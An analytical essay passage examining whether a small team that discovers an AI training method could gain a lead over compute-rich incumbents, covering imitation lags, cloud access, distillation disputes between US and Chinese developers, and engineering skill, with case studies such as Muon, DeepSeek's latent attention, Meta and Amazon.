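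The lead grows from 10× to 24.5× only when compute is measured in units of the old method, which neither developer uses any more. With the new method, the follower would still catch up by getting ten times as many chips. The insight changes how much better a model those chips can train. Ten times the compute removes about 14% of the loss above the floor with LSTMs and about 19% with transformers. The transformer therefore made a lead in compute more valuable, but by much less than the growth from 10× to 24.5× suggests. The incumbent also still faces diminishing returns. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, adding scale dependence to the model would not change the result that developers on small budgets eventually catch up on bounded measures.

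### Finding an insight and using it

A developer may need a lot of compute to benefit from a method that somebody else discovered with very little. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out from the original papers how much compute the inventors had used. About half of the methods could have been developed with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A quarter took almost no compute to develop, often because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result. The experiments in the transformer paper used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of what xAI used to train Grok 4.

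These figures understate the compute that discovery takes. They leave out failed experiments, most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, and everything that closed companies have kept to themselves. Among methods that needed a significant number of operations, the compute used to develop each method also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, developing a typical method in 2028 will take $10^{24}$ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett notes, however, that researchers used the compute they had, and that under a tight limit they would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

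AI companies behave as though research needs a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the final training runs of its models only 10%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai after both companies listed their shares, and found that final runs were a small part of their spending on research and development compute too. They caution that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so experiments' share of the operations actually performed could be lower than their share of spending.

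Epoch AI observes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Companies behind the frontier could in principle save on research by copying the leaders' findings, but these two evidently still have to find out what works in their own models. Epoch AI doubts that such copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Scale dependence also makes it harder for small groups to recognize good methods, because a method that is excellent at the frontier may look useless in a small test. A team with only enough compute for the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' two models would have concluded that both simplified forms of attention were harmful. A developer with more compute sees larger gains and can recognize them more easily. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had invented the transformer. At the scale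 of 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. An incumbent is therefore more likely to find such an insight independently, even if the original discoverer keeps it secret.

Tom Davidson doubts that researchers need experiments near frontier size, because they can run a series of small ones and extrapolate. He makes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which discusses whether AI systems doing AI research would run short of compute, but it applies equally to human teams with few chips. He adds that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen sharply. If those experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed,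 and he sees no sign that it did.

Josephson calls this a fair point but thinks "small" experiments are now much larger than they used to be. A small experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can get, and that is probably enough to reveal which methods improve with scale. This is a reasonable reply, but if mid-sized experiments are enough, the advantage in discovery belongs to well-funded companies in general, and having the most compute adds little to it.

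The scaling runs on LSTMs and transformers give each view some support. The final experiments clearly showed the transformer's steeper curve, and a small group could have run them, since they took three days on eight V100s, a chip several generations old. But the team already knew which design had won, and its sensitivity tests show that such runs are little help in estimating the size of a gain at the frontier. A developer deciding whether to use a new method in an expensive training run would want to know whether the gain was 485× or 35,860× or, more realistically, whether the method would help at all.

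More and better researchers might make up for a shortage of compute by choosing their experiments well. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far this is possible, using headcounts, wages and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated two conflicting elasticities, 2.58 and −0.10. They reasoned that when one input becomes cheaper, companies will switch to it heavily if it can replace the other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies' use of compute per employee rose steeply, which gives the higher figure in the first version of the model.

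The second version is based on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This gives the lower figure, which would mean that extra researchers can hardly make up for missing experiments. The first version is appropriate if small experiments are informative and the second if only large ones are, which is close to what Davidson and Josephson dispute.

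Neither estimate settles the question. If the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, but it made an enormous one. The second relies on the crude assumption that research compute was a third of training compute for every company in every year, a ratio Whitfill and Wu took from one press report on how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also fits badly with a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

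## Can the discoverer obtain compute before rivals copy the insight?

A small team that finds a large insight will probably have too little compute to exploit it, but the team can try to get more before others adopt the method. *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) addresses the same problem in other industries by examining why innovating firms often earn little from their inventions while imitators and customers benefit.

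In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, Teece argues that who profits from an innovation depends largely on how easily others can copy it. Coca-Cola can keep its syrup formula secret, but nobody can protect the Simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use after reading a description of it. The outcome also depends on who owns the complementary assets, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. The innovator has time to buy or build these assets if copying is hard, but the firms that already own them have the advantage if it is easy. Teece sees no point in building such an asset when imitators can do it faster and cheaper.

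His main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing to use it, and EMI could provide neither. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead to Technicare, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. An EMI engineer shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year the collapse of its scanner business forced EMI to sell itself.

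EMI still had about three years before its strongest competitor took an order. Those years were not enough for profit, which is Teece's subject. But a developer seeking a decisive strategic advantage might need only a short period with sole access to the technology, so an innovator can lose commercially and still have had a dangerous lead.

AI chips also don't fit neatly into Teece's distinction between specialized assets, which suit one particular innovation, and generic ones, like the machines in a running-shoe factory, which an innovator can hire. They look generic, since an H100 can run almost any current training method. But Teece assumes that generic equipment is easy to find or to add, and Nvidia alone supplied an estimated 98% of data-centre GPUs in early 2024, so a discoverer may not be able to get the chips it needs.

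### Concentration and fast entry

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's framework to generative AI in 2024 and predicted a highly concentrated market. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep new firms out for long. They expect incumbents to keep them out by controlling six complementary assets:

- computing infrastructure for training
- the capacity to run finished models for customers
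- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- large stocks of non-public data
- feedback from users that improves the model

As an example of the cost, they cite Meta's plan to own 350,000 H100s, worth about $10 billion at retail prices, by the end of 2024. They think newcomers will mostly build applications on the incumbents' models, as app developers do on smartphones.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the cost of making a model gives reason to expect the same outcome. Training is a large fixed cost, estimated at 130 million dollars in compute for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, while serving one more customer costs little. A developer with many customers can therefore spend less on training per customer than a small one. Spending on compute for frontier models has also roughly tripled every year. Unless revenue grows as fast, the market will support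 fewer and fewer developers.

Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition in the AI market. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of answers. OpenAI's newest model was still first, but users would have preferred its answer to that of Google's best model only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this to mean that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough.

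A market can be concentrated without a dominant leader. Four rich companies with nearly equal models would fit the prediction of Azoulay and colleagues, but none of them would have a decisive lead. Three of the top four developers in late 2024 had begun as start-ups, which fits the prediction less well, but all three had backers who could pay for frontier-scale compute. Their success is evidence that money can buy entry, but it is weak evidence about whether an insight would be enough without that money.

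Google's record counts more strongly against the claim that incumbents gain most. Its researchers invented the transformer and it had plenty of compute, yet OpenAI, which released its first GPT model in 2018, led the field in language models for years. Korinek and Vipra write that the rapid rise of these models surprised both of Google's AI divisions. An incumbent gains from an insight only if it recognizes what the insight is good for, and Google took so long to do this that OpenAI, a much smaller company, had time to find a wealthy partner.

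### Two delays

Let $T_c$ be the time the discoverer needs to obtain enough compute and $T_i$ the imitation lag, both counted here from the day of the discovery. Then

$$\text{exclusive lead} = \max(0,\ T_i - T_c)$$

Suppose rivals need six months to copy the insight. If the discoverer can rent chips in three months, it has three months in which nobody else can use the method at scale. If it has to spend eighteen months building a data centre, it has no lead, because its rivals will have been using the method for a year before it can start.

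However, the discoverer may start training before an incumbent and still finish after it. Suppose the incumbent copies the insight in month 6 and its cluster can train the new model in two months, giving it a model in month 8. To finish first, the discoverer needs enough compute, early enough, to train its own model before then.

| How the discoverer gets compute | Chips ready | Training time | Model finished | Compared with the incumbent |
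|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents as much as the incumbent has | Month 3 | 2 months | Month 5 | 3 months ahead |
| Rents half as much | Month 3 | 4 months | Month 7 | 1 month ahead |
| Rents a tenth as much | Month 3 | 20 months | Month 23 | 15 months behind |
| Builds as much as the incumbent has | Month 18 | 2 months | Month 20 | 12 months behind |

With these numbers, a discoverer that takes three months to rent compute needs more than 40% of the incumbent's compute to finish first. The 18 months assumed for construction may be too pessimistic, since xAI went from its founding to a top-three model in 17 months. But a discoverer that matched xAI's pace would still finish nine months after the incumbent.

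The two delays also affect each other. A team that wants billions of dollars has to convince funders that its method works, and rivals learn from a convincing demonstration that there is something to find. Teece points out that an innovator may be able to buy up scarce capacity before announcing its invention. Ideally, an AI developer with a secret method would do this, but a small team can usually raise the money only by revealing what it has.

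### What each route to compute costs

OpenAI gave up some control to raise capital. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it needed money for compute. Microsoft had invested nearly 14 billion dollars by late 2024. After raising another 6.6 billion from investors that October, OpenAI committed to a restructuring that would leave the non-profit with only a minority stake. xAI had an easier start because its founder, unlike most people who might discover an algorithm, was already extremely rich and owned X, a social network with useful training data.

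Renting is the quickest way for a team with money but no data centre to get compute. MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, a summary of work by Azoulay and colleagues, concludes that new entrants will probably have to rent both infrastructure and capabilities. A long contract probably costs less per hour than a short one, but it commits the team to payments that only a company expecting large revenues can be sure of making.

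Even a team with money sometimes cannot rent enough compute. Microsoft and Anthropic have both said that a shortage of compute cost them considerable revenue, according to Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), a translation of Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic's account of visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics developers. An unknown team would have to compete with such companies for the same chips. Money helps even less in China, because American export controls cut off most of the supply of advanced chips.

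A partnership with a cloud company can provide a lot of compute at once, but it gives the partner power over the developer. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models. They warned that Microsoft could use its position to "strangle" the smaller company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, took investment from both Google and Amazon, which gave it more than one source of chips, though both investors build rival models. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreements for over 10 gigawatts of capacity with five companies, according to Huxiu, and OpenAI had made plans for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, so neither depended on a single partner any longer. This was possible because both were by then among the industry's largest customers.

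For a discoverer with a secret, the greater danger in a partnership is that the partner copies the technology and competes, as Teece describes. The danger is greatest when the innovator cannot protect its idea and the partner owns something few others can offer. A small team is in that position if it runs a new training method on the chips of a company that trains its own models. Contracts and encryption may help, but the partner's engineers are likely to learn a good deal about a large training run if they help get it working.

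The last possibility is to sell to an incumbent, as DeepMind did to Google in 2014. More recent deals have mostly avoided a formal takeover. In March 2024 Microsoft paid 650 million dollars to license technology from the start-up Inflection and hired its founders and most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for all three. A sale gives the discoverers access to the incumbent's compute almost immediately, so $T_c$ is very short, but any lead now belongs to the incumbent.

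### How rivals learn an insight

Until late 2022, most AI developers published their findings fairly freely. Korinek and Vipra say that competition after the release of ChatGPT changed this and made it harder for newcomers to catch up. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4, for example, or how it assembled the training data. A company can sell access to a model and still keep the model's design secret. EMI could not do this with its scanner, because any competitor could buy one and open it.

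Rivals can also learn from a finished model if they have its weights. In early 2023 Meta offered its Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Within a month, outside groups had produced versions that followed instructions or ran on weaker hardware. By the end of the year, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were based on Llama or its direct descendants. Azoulay and colleagues regard this as evidence that secrecy fails, but these groups were adapting a model Meta had already paid to train. The leak did not give them the compute or the skill to train the next one.

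Some of that skill is hard to write down. Azoulay and colleagues compare model training to the early years of recombinant DNA research, when the basic science was public but newcomers still had to work alongside the pioneers to learn the techniques. People take this kind of knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders brought theirs from OpenAI, and Azhar and Petrovic report that researchers in China carry technical know-how from one company to another. Companies can slow this spread with high pay, confidentiality agreements and, where the law allows, non-compete agreements.

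None of these measures prevents another team from having the same idea. The less compute a method takes to find, the more likely a small group is to find it first, and the sooner other teams are likely to find it too. Many of the methods that Barnett examined could be found using only hardware that universities and small companies can afford. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, gives rivals another way to catch up without learning the method.

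### Muon

The history of an optimizer called Muon provides dates for some of these steps. An optimizer is the rule that determines how a model's parameters change after each batch of training data. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix. If the proposed change to that matrix is $M = U\Sigma V^{\mathrm{T}}$, where $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the change in each direction, Muon applies approximately $UV^{\mathrm{T}}$ instead. The change then has about the same strength in every direction, so a few dominant directions no longer determine most of what the layer learns.

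Keller Jordan and collaborators developed the Muon optimizer for a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. The contest's record table in *modded nanogpt* dates Muon's first use to 4 October 2024, when it cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon optimizer* that using Muon let a model learn over 30% more from the same data and added less than 3% to the running time. They published the code, so rivals could use the idea without stealing or rediscovering it.

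*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, February 2025) described how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had made Muon work on a much larger model. At first, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as the team scaled up, partly because some parameters grew too large for the number format that the chips used. The team then shrank all the parameters slightly at every step, a standard technique called weight decay, and adjusted the size of each update to the shape of the matrix. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the training compute. Moonshot then used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens, or pieces of words.

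The method therefore took about four months to get from a contest on eight chips to a serious training run at another company. Liu and colleagues mention that, at the same time, other people were adding weight decay to Muon and studying how to scale its updates, so even the corrections were discovered in parallel.

Large developers still had engineering to do before they could use Muon, because it needs the whole matrix to calculate an update and they split their matrices among many chips. Moonshot wrote and released software to deal with this, but *Dion* (April 2025) estimated that the software would repeat too much work on a model as big as the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. NVIDIA later found that using Muon to train Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 256 of its GB300 chips slowed training by only about 2%.

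Other developers had begun to use Muon in the meantime. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (May 2025), from the start-up Essential AI, reported that Muon kept its advantage over AdamW with very large batches of data. Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 with it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (July 2026) described tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters, in which Muon did at least as well as AdamW. It also found that one type of layer worked better with AdamW, which the original contest could not have shown.

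Jordan and his collaborators chose not to keep Muon secret. If they had, they would have needed about as much compute as Moonshot to train a similar model with it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Moonshot's model uses about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, so its training run took roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP. The eight H100s from the contest, working at 40% of their maximum speed, would have needed about a year. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, a small start-up could have rented the same amount of computing for about 140,000 dollars and finished much sooner by using more chips at once.

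A run the size of Grok 4's, at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, would cost about 700 million dollars at the same price, before any spending on experiments. If Muon halved that, the team would still need 350 million dollars. An incumbent able to pay the full amount could save 350 million dollars or train a better model for the same money. Muon could have helped a small team train a good model cheaply, but a 2× gain would not have made a frontier run affordable for it. The team would also have had to discover on its own that the original version of Muon worked poorly at large scale.

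### DeepSeek's latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its V2 model in May 2024. The technique compresses a model's record of the text it has already read, and according to Huxiu it reduced the memory required by over 93%. DeepSeek published the method, and within about a year it had spread to Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Ant Group's Ling-2.5. That timing is approximate for the group as a whole, and developers may have decided to use the technique long before they released models that used it.

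This is much slower than the four months Moonshot took to scale up Muon. One likely reason is that a new form of attention also requires changes to the software that runs the finished model for customers. Developers may also wait for their next major model before changing its architecture. Several of the Chinese developers accept only changes that improve efficiency by at least 20%. Smaller improvements may therefore be used only by their inventors for a long time, even after publication, though improvements that small would not give anybody a decisive lead.

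DeepSeek and Jordan's group both published their work, so neither case shows how long a secret would last. GPT-4 is a closer comparison, because OpenAI released it in March 2023 without explaining how it was built. Anthropic's best model briefly held first place on the user leaderboard a year later, and by November 2024 another 15 or so developers had passed the original GPT-4. Some of that delay came from rivals having to obtain their own compute, so they probably took less than a year to learn OpenAI's methods.

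A small discoverer would have a better chance if rivals took a full year to copy the insight. In the example above, the incumbent would then finish in month 14 instead of month 8. A discoverer that rented chips in three months would need only about 18% of the incumbent's compute to finish first, down from 40%. With a tenth of the incumbent's compute, it would still finish nine months after the incumbent.

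## How far do data and engineering skill limit who can use an insight?

A team that rents enough chips in time still needs training data and people who can run the training. Bostrom was unsure in 2017 how much data would matter. For a team with a new method, data now looks like a smaller obstacle than compute, since money can buy most of the data a language model needs. Engineering skill is harder to buy quickly, and even Meta was short of it for more than a year.

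### Which data can a newcomer get?

Language models get most of their general knowledge from public text, such as web pages and computer code. Any developer can collect this text, so incumbents' main advantage is having better tools for choosing and cleaning it. Better algorithms, such as Muon, also let models learn more from the same amount of text.

Companies rarely sell the private data that their own products generate. A developer can license a publisher's archive, but it probably can't buy ByteDance's videos or the usage data from Xiaomi's devices. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on an investor's blog, Interconnected, rates both as at least as good as what Apple or Google has. Better algorithms may reduce how much of this data a developer needs, but they can't supply facts that appear nowhere else. Such data may not help much in building the best general model, though.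 Meta's language models trailed even though the company had held the posts and messages of billions of people for years.

Records of how people use a model are also useful because they show which answers users accept and where the model goes wrong. A newcomer can pay people to try its model and rate the results, but it mostly has to attract its own users to get these records. This favours companies that already have an audience. Meta's assistant Muse, for example, reached the top of Apple's App Store in September 2026, the month it came out (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*).

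Reinforcement learning needs tasks for the model to practise and a grader, usually a program, that decides whether each attempt succeeded. A task might be to repair broken software so that it passes a set of tests. Developers can buy these tasks and graders. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists purchased training environments among what Chinese developers get from the United States. Interconnected describes the data industry as low-margin and easy to enter, and predicts that Chinese suppliers will meet whatever demand there is. But incumbents can withhold the tasks they build, and a developer with a strong model can use it to write more.

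Purchased tasks may also teach a narrower range of skills than a developer wants. When Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model in December, it also published scores for a dozen other models. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On a private set of very long tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 60.1, Ergo 20.5 and Kimi 13.1. This may be because many developers have practice tasks that resemble the public tests, but few have good long ones. But long tasks may instead demand more general ability, which would suggest that the gap comes from compute and methods.

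### Learning from another company's model

Distillation lets a developer avoid much of the work of producing data. The developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects its answers and trains a "student" model on them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* distinguishes this from the original technique of 2015, in which the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible output. A company that sells access to a model usually returns only text. If the teacher answers question $x$ with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the student's training reduces

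$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers using the same calculation that developers use for ordinary text, so it requires no new method. The student becomes more likely to produce each token of the teacher's answer. If the answer includes the working, the student also learns how to break up a problem, when to check a result and which tool to use next.

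The saving is largest on tasks that the student can hardly do. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. With reinforcement learning alone, its developer would need an average of 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. A teacher that solves half of these problems provides a worked solution every two attempts on average. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), which is otherwise sceptical about distillation's importance, accepts that it is a very efficient way to get reasoning started.

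Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told the reporters that using US models to train Chinese ones was attractive because a team can keep a good answer from an expensive query and train on it again. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

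That project was cheap partly because other people had paid for both models. OpenAI had worked out how to make o1 reason, and Alibaba had already trained the student, a model with 72 billion parameters. AsiaOne's article notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A developer can take a student further by adding its own training, but it then needs data, compute and methods again.

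The teacher can be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, instead of an American model whose developer forbids the practice. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough for this. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model independently, then used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin teaching it to follow instructions. A small team with a new training method could likewise get a decent supply of examples without a large data budget. If the method were meant to produce abilities that no existing model has, the team would have to find data for those abilities elsewhere.

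### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They alleged that the companies hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", shared bulk-bought subscriptions among their developers and tried to extract the models' reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it greatly reduced the time and money they needed to train a frontier model.

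Much of the public evidence on scale comes from Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, collects the company's figures:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

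SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts and that they cover different periods. The counts also don't correspond very closely to success. DeepSeek had by far the lowest count but was the first to come close to the frontier, though it may have relied more on other companies' models. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of that model's release, so imitators can start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately, even if training on them takes much longer.

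The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out months after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so they could have helped only with later versions.

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese commerce ministry responded that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the September advisory, the foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed China's progress to scientific self-reliance.

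Moonshot had already faced the more specific charge that it built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The dates are a good argument against the view that K3 was mostly a copy of Fable 5. But two weeks might still be long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stage of training, and the agencies also list several older Claude models among those they say Moonshot distilled.

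It is harder to establish how much of China's progress came from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* suggests that losing access would not hold Chinese developers back much, while Interconnected predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones with their own data.

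SCSP accepts that Chinese engineering has improved and that test scores alone cannot separate its effect from that of training on American models' answers. The amount of text doesn't settle the question either. A billion tokens is less than 0.02% of what Moonshot used to train even its 16-billion-parameter Muon model, but a small number of excellent examples can have a large effect late in training. A fair comparison would train the same model with and without the American answers, but the accused companies have little reason to publish one.

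American companies are now trying to restrict distillation, which should in time provide a rough test of how much Chinese developers rely on it. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) observed in December that no Chinese model was among the top ten on a leading index and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth. But the index had just adopted harder tests, and the same model had been fourth under the old ones, so its fall isn't yet evidence that Chinese developers were relying on distillation.

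If the American official's view is correct, it would weaken one part of the complementarity argument and strengthen another. Developers could get much of the benefit of an insight without learning it, so secrecy would protect the leader less than the leader hoped. But those developers would fall behind whenever the leader kept its best model to itself.

### What engineers add

Two developers with the same number of chips can get very different amounts of training from them. The useful compute in a training run is roughly

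$$C = N \times s \times u \times r \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is each chip's maximum speed, $u$ is the share of that speed the training program achieves, $r$ is the share of the time the cluster is actually running and $t$ is the length of the run. Suppose one team gets 40% of the maximum speed and keeps its cluster running 95% of the time, while another manages 25% and 75%. The first team gets about twice as much training from the same hardware, which is as much as Moonshot gained from Muon.

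A cluster gets harder to keep running as it grows, because one faulty chip can stop thousands of others that are waiting for its results. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour. Engineers have to save the model's state often, and when a fault occurs they have to find it and restart quickly. Meta kept the run going more than 90% of the time.

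Utilisation is also often low because chips are waiting for numbers from memory or from other chips, so engineers overlap calculation with communication. They can also store numbers less precisely. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but rounding errors can build up and ruin the model. The team has to work out which calculations tolerate lower precision and keep the rest at higher precision, as DeepSeek did for V3.

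Better engineering can speed up a team already at 40% of the maximum speed by at most 2.5 times. Excellent engineering can therefore make up for a moderate shortage of chips but not a tenfold one, unless the team also finds better algorithms.

Published papers usually describe the configuration that worked and leave out most of the failed runs and early signs of trouble, which is a reason for companies to hire people who have done the work before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. It also points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models. Skill and compute thus tend to be in the same companies, so it is hard to tell how much of an incumbent's lead is due to either.

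Having plenty of chips may also make a developer less careful with them. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst, told Osmonbekov (2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*) that a shortage of compute led Chinese developers to find forms of attention that need much less of it, whereas American developers at first just used more.

### Rich developers that trailed

Meta's record suggests that money and chips are not enough to reach the frontier. Korinek and Vipra describe it as a latecomer to language models, whose first Llama was clearly below the frontier in February 2023. Meta then bought chips on a huge scale, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, still fell short of the best models of the time. Its weaknesses were probably in research decisions, such as which methods and data to use, rather than in cluster management, since it had run Llama 3 so reliably.

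Meta responded by hiring a new research team at great expense and building more data centres. It introduced the team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In September, its AI chief still described a later version as edging closer to OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it trained at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus site and called a true frontier model (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*).

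Forlini reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, found a substantial improvement on Meta's earlier models, and that another, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. Less than two months later, though, 祁 described the top ten on Artificial Analysis's index as basically Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta had probably come close to the frontier but not quite joined the leaders.

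Meta took 18 months to get from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder. Compute alone had not been enough, but a company with Meta's money could evidently hire researchers with much of the skill it lacked. It's impossible to say how much the new researchers contributed, because Meta also planned to spend $145 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as the year before.

Amazon is a less clear case. Ergo solved 65.4% of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon had kept out of Ergo's training data, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. But Amazon designed Ergo to be fast and cheap. *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) puts its cost at about a tenth of Opus 5.5's, and *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a version on Amazon's own chips that produces 2,200 tokens a second. Customers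 can also download the model and adapt it to their own data. The company would have made different choices if it had wanted the most capable model possible, so the gap to Opus 5.5 is weak evidence of what Amazon could build.

The comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative, because Ergo costs only about 10% less per task, although it is 50% faster. Ergo did better on Amazon's private tests and Kimi did better on most of the public ones. So Amazon, one of the largest owners of data centres in the world, produced a model roughly level with one from Moonshot, a Chinese start-up under export controls. Amazon may have put far less than its full resources into Ergo, but having those resources didn't guarantee it a large lead.

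Complementarity therefore also limits what a developer can gain from compute alone. If $E = A \times C$, each extra unit of compute adds only $A$ units of effective compute, so a developer with poor methods gets little from a new data centre. The earlier comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5 is an example. The claim that incumbents gain most from an insight should apply only to those that can use it. An incumbent that needs 18 months to assemble the right team has a long imitation lag, even if it reads about the insight on the first day.

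A small discoverer has some bargaining power with rich companies that have fallen behind. Suppose a leader has algorithmic efficiency $A = 1$ and compute $C = 1$, while a laggard has $A = 0.2$ and $C = 5$, so their effective compute, $A \times C$, is equal. If a new method replaces the old ones completely and gives anyone who uses it $A = 3$, the leader's effective compute rises to 3 and the laggard's to 15. The laggard would therefore gain more than the leader from buying the discoverer's company, provided it could also keep the people who knew how to make the method work.

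## What did DeepSeek's methods save, and what did they still require?

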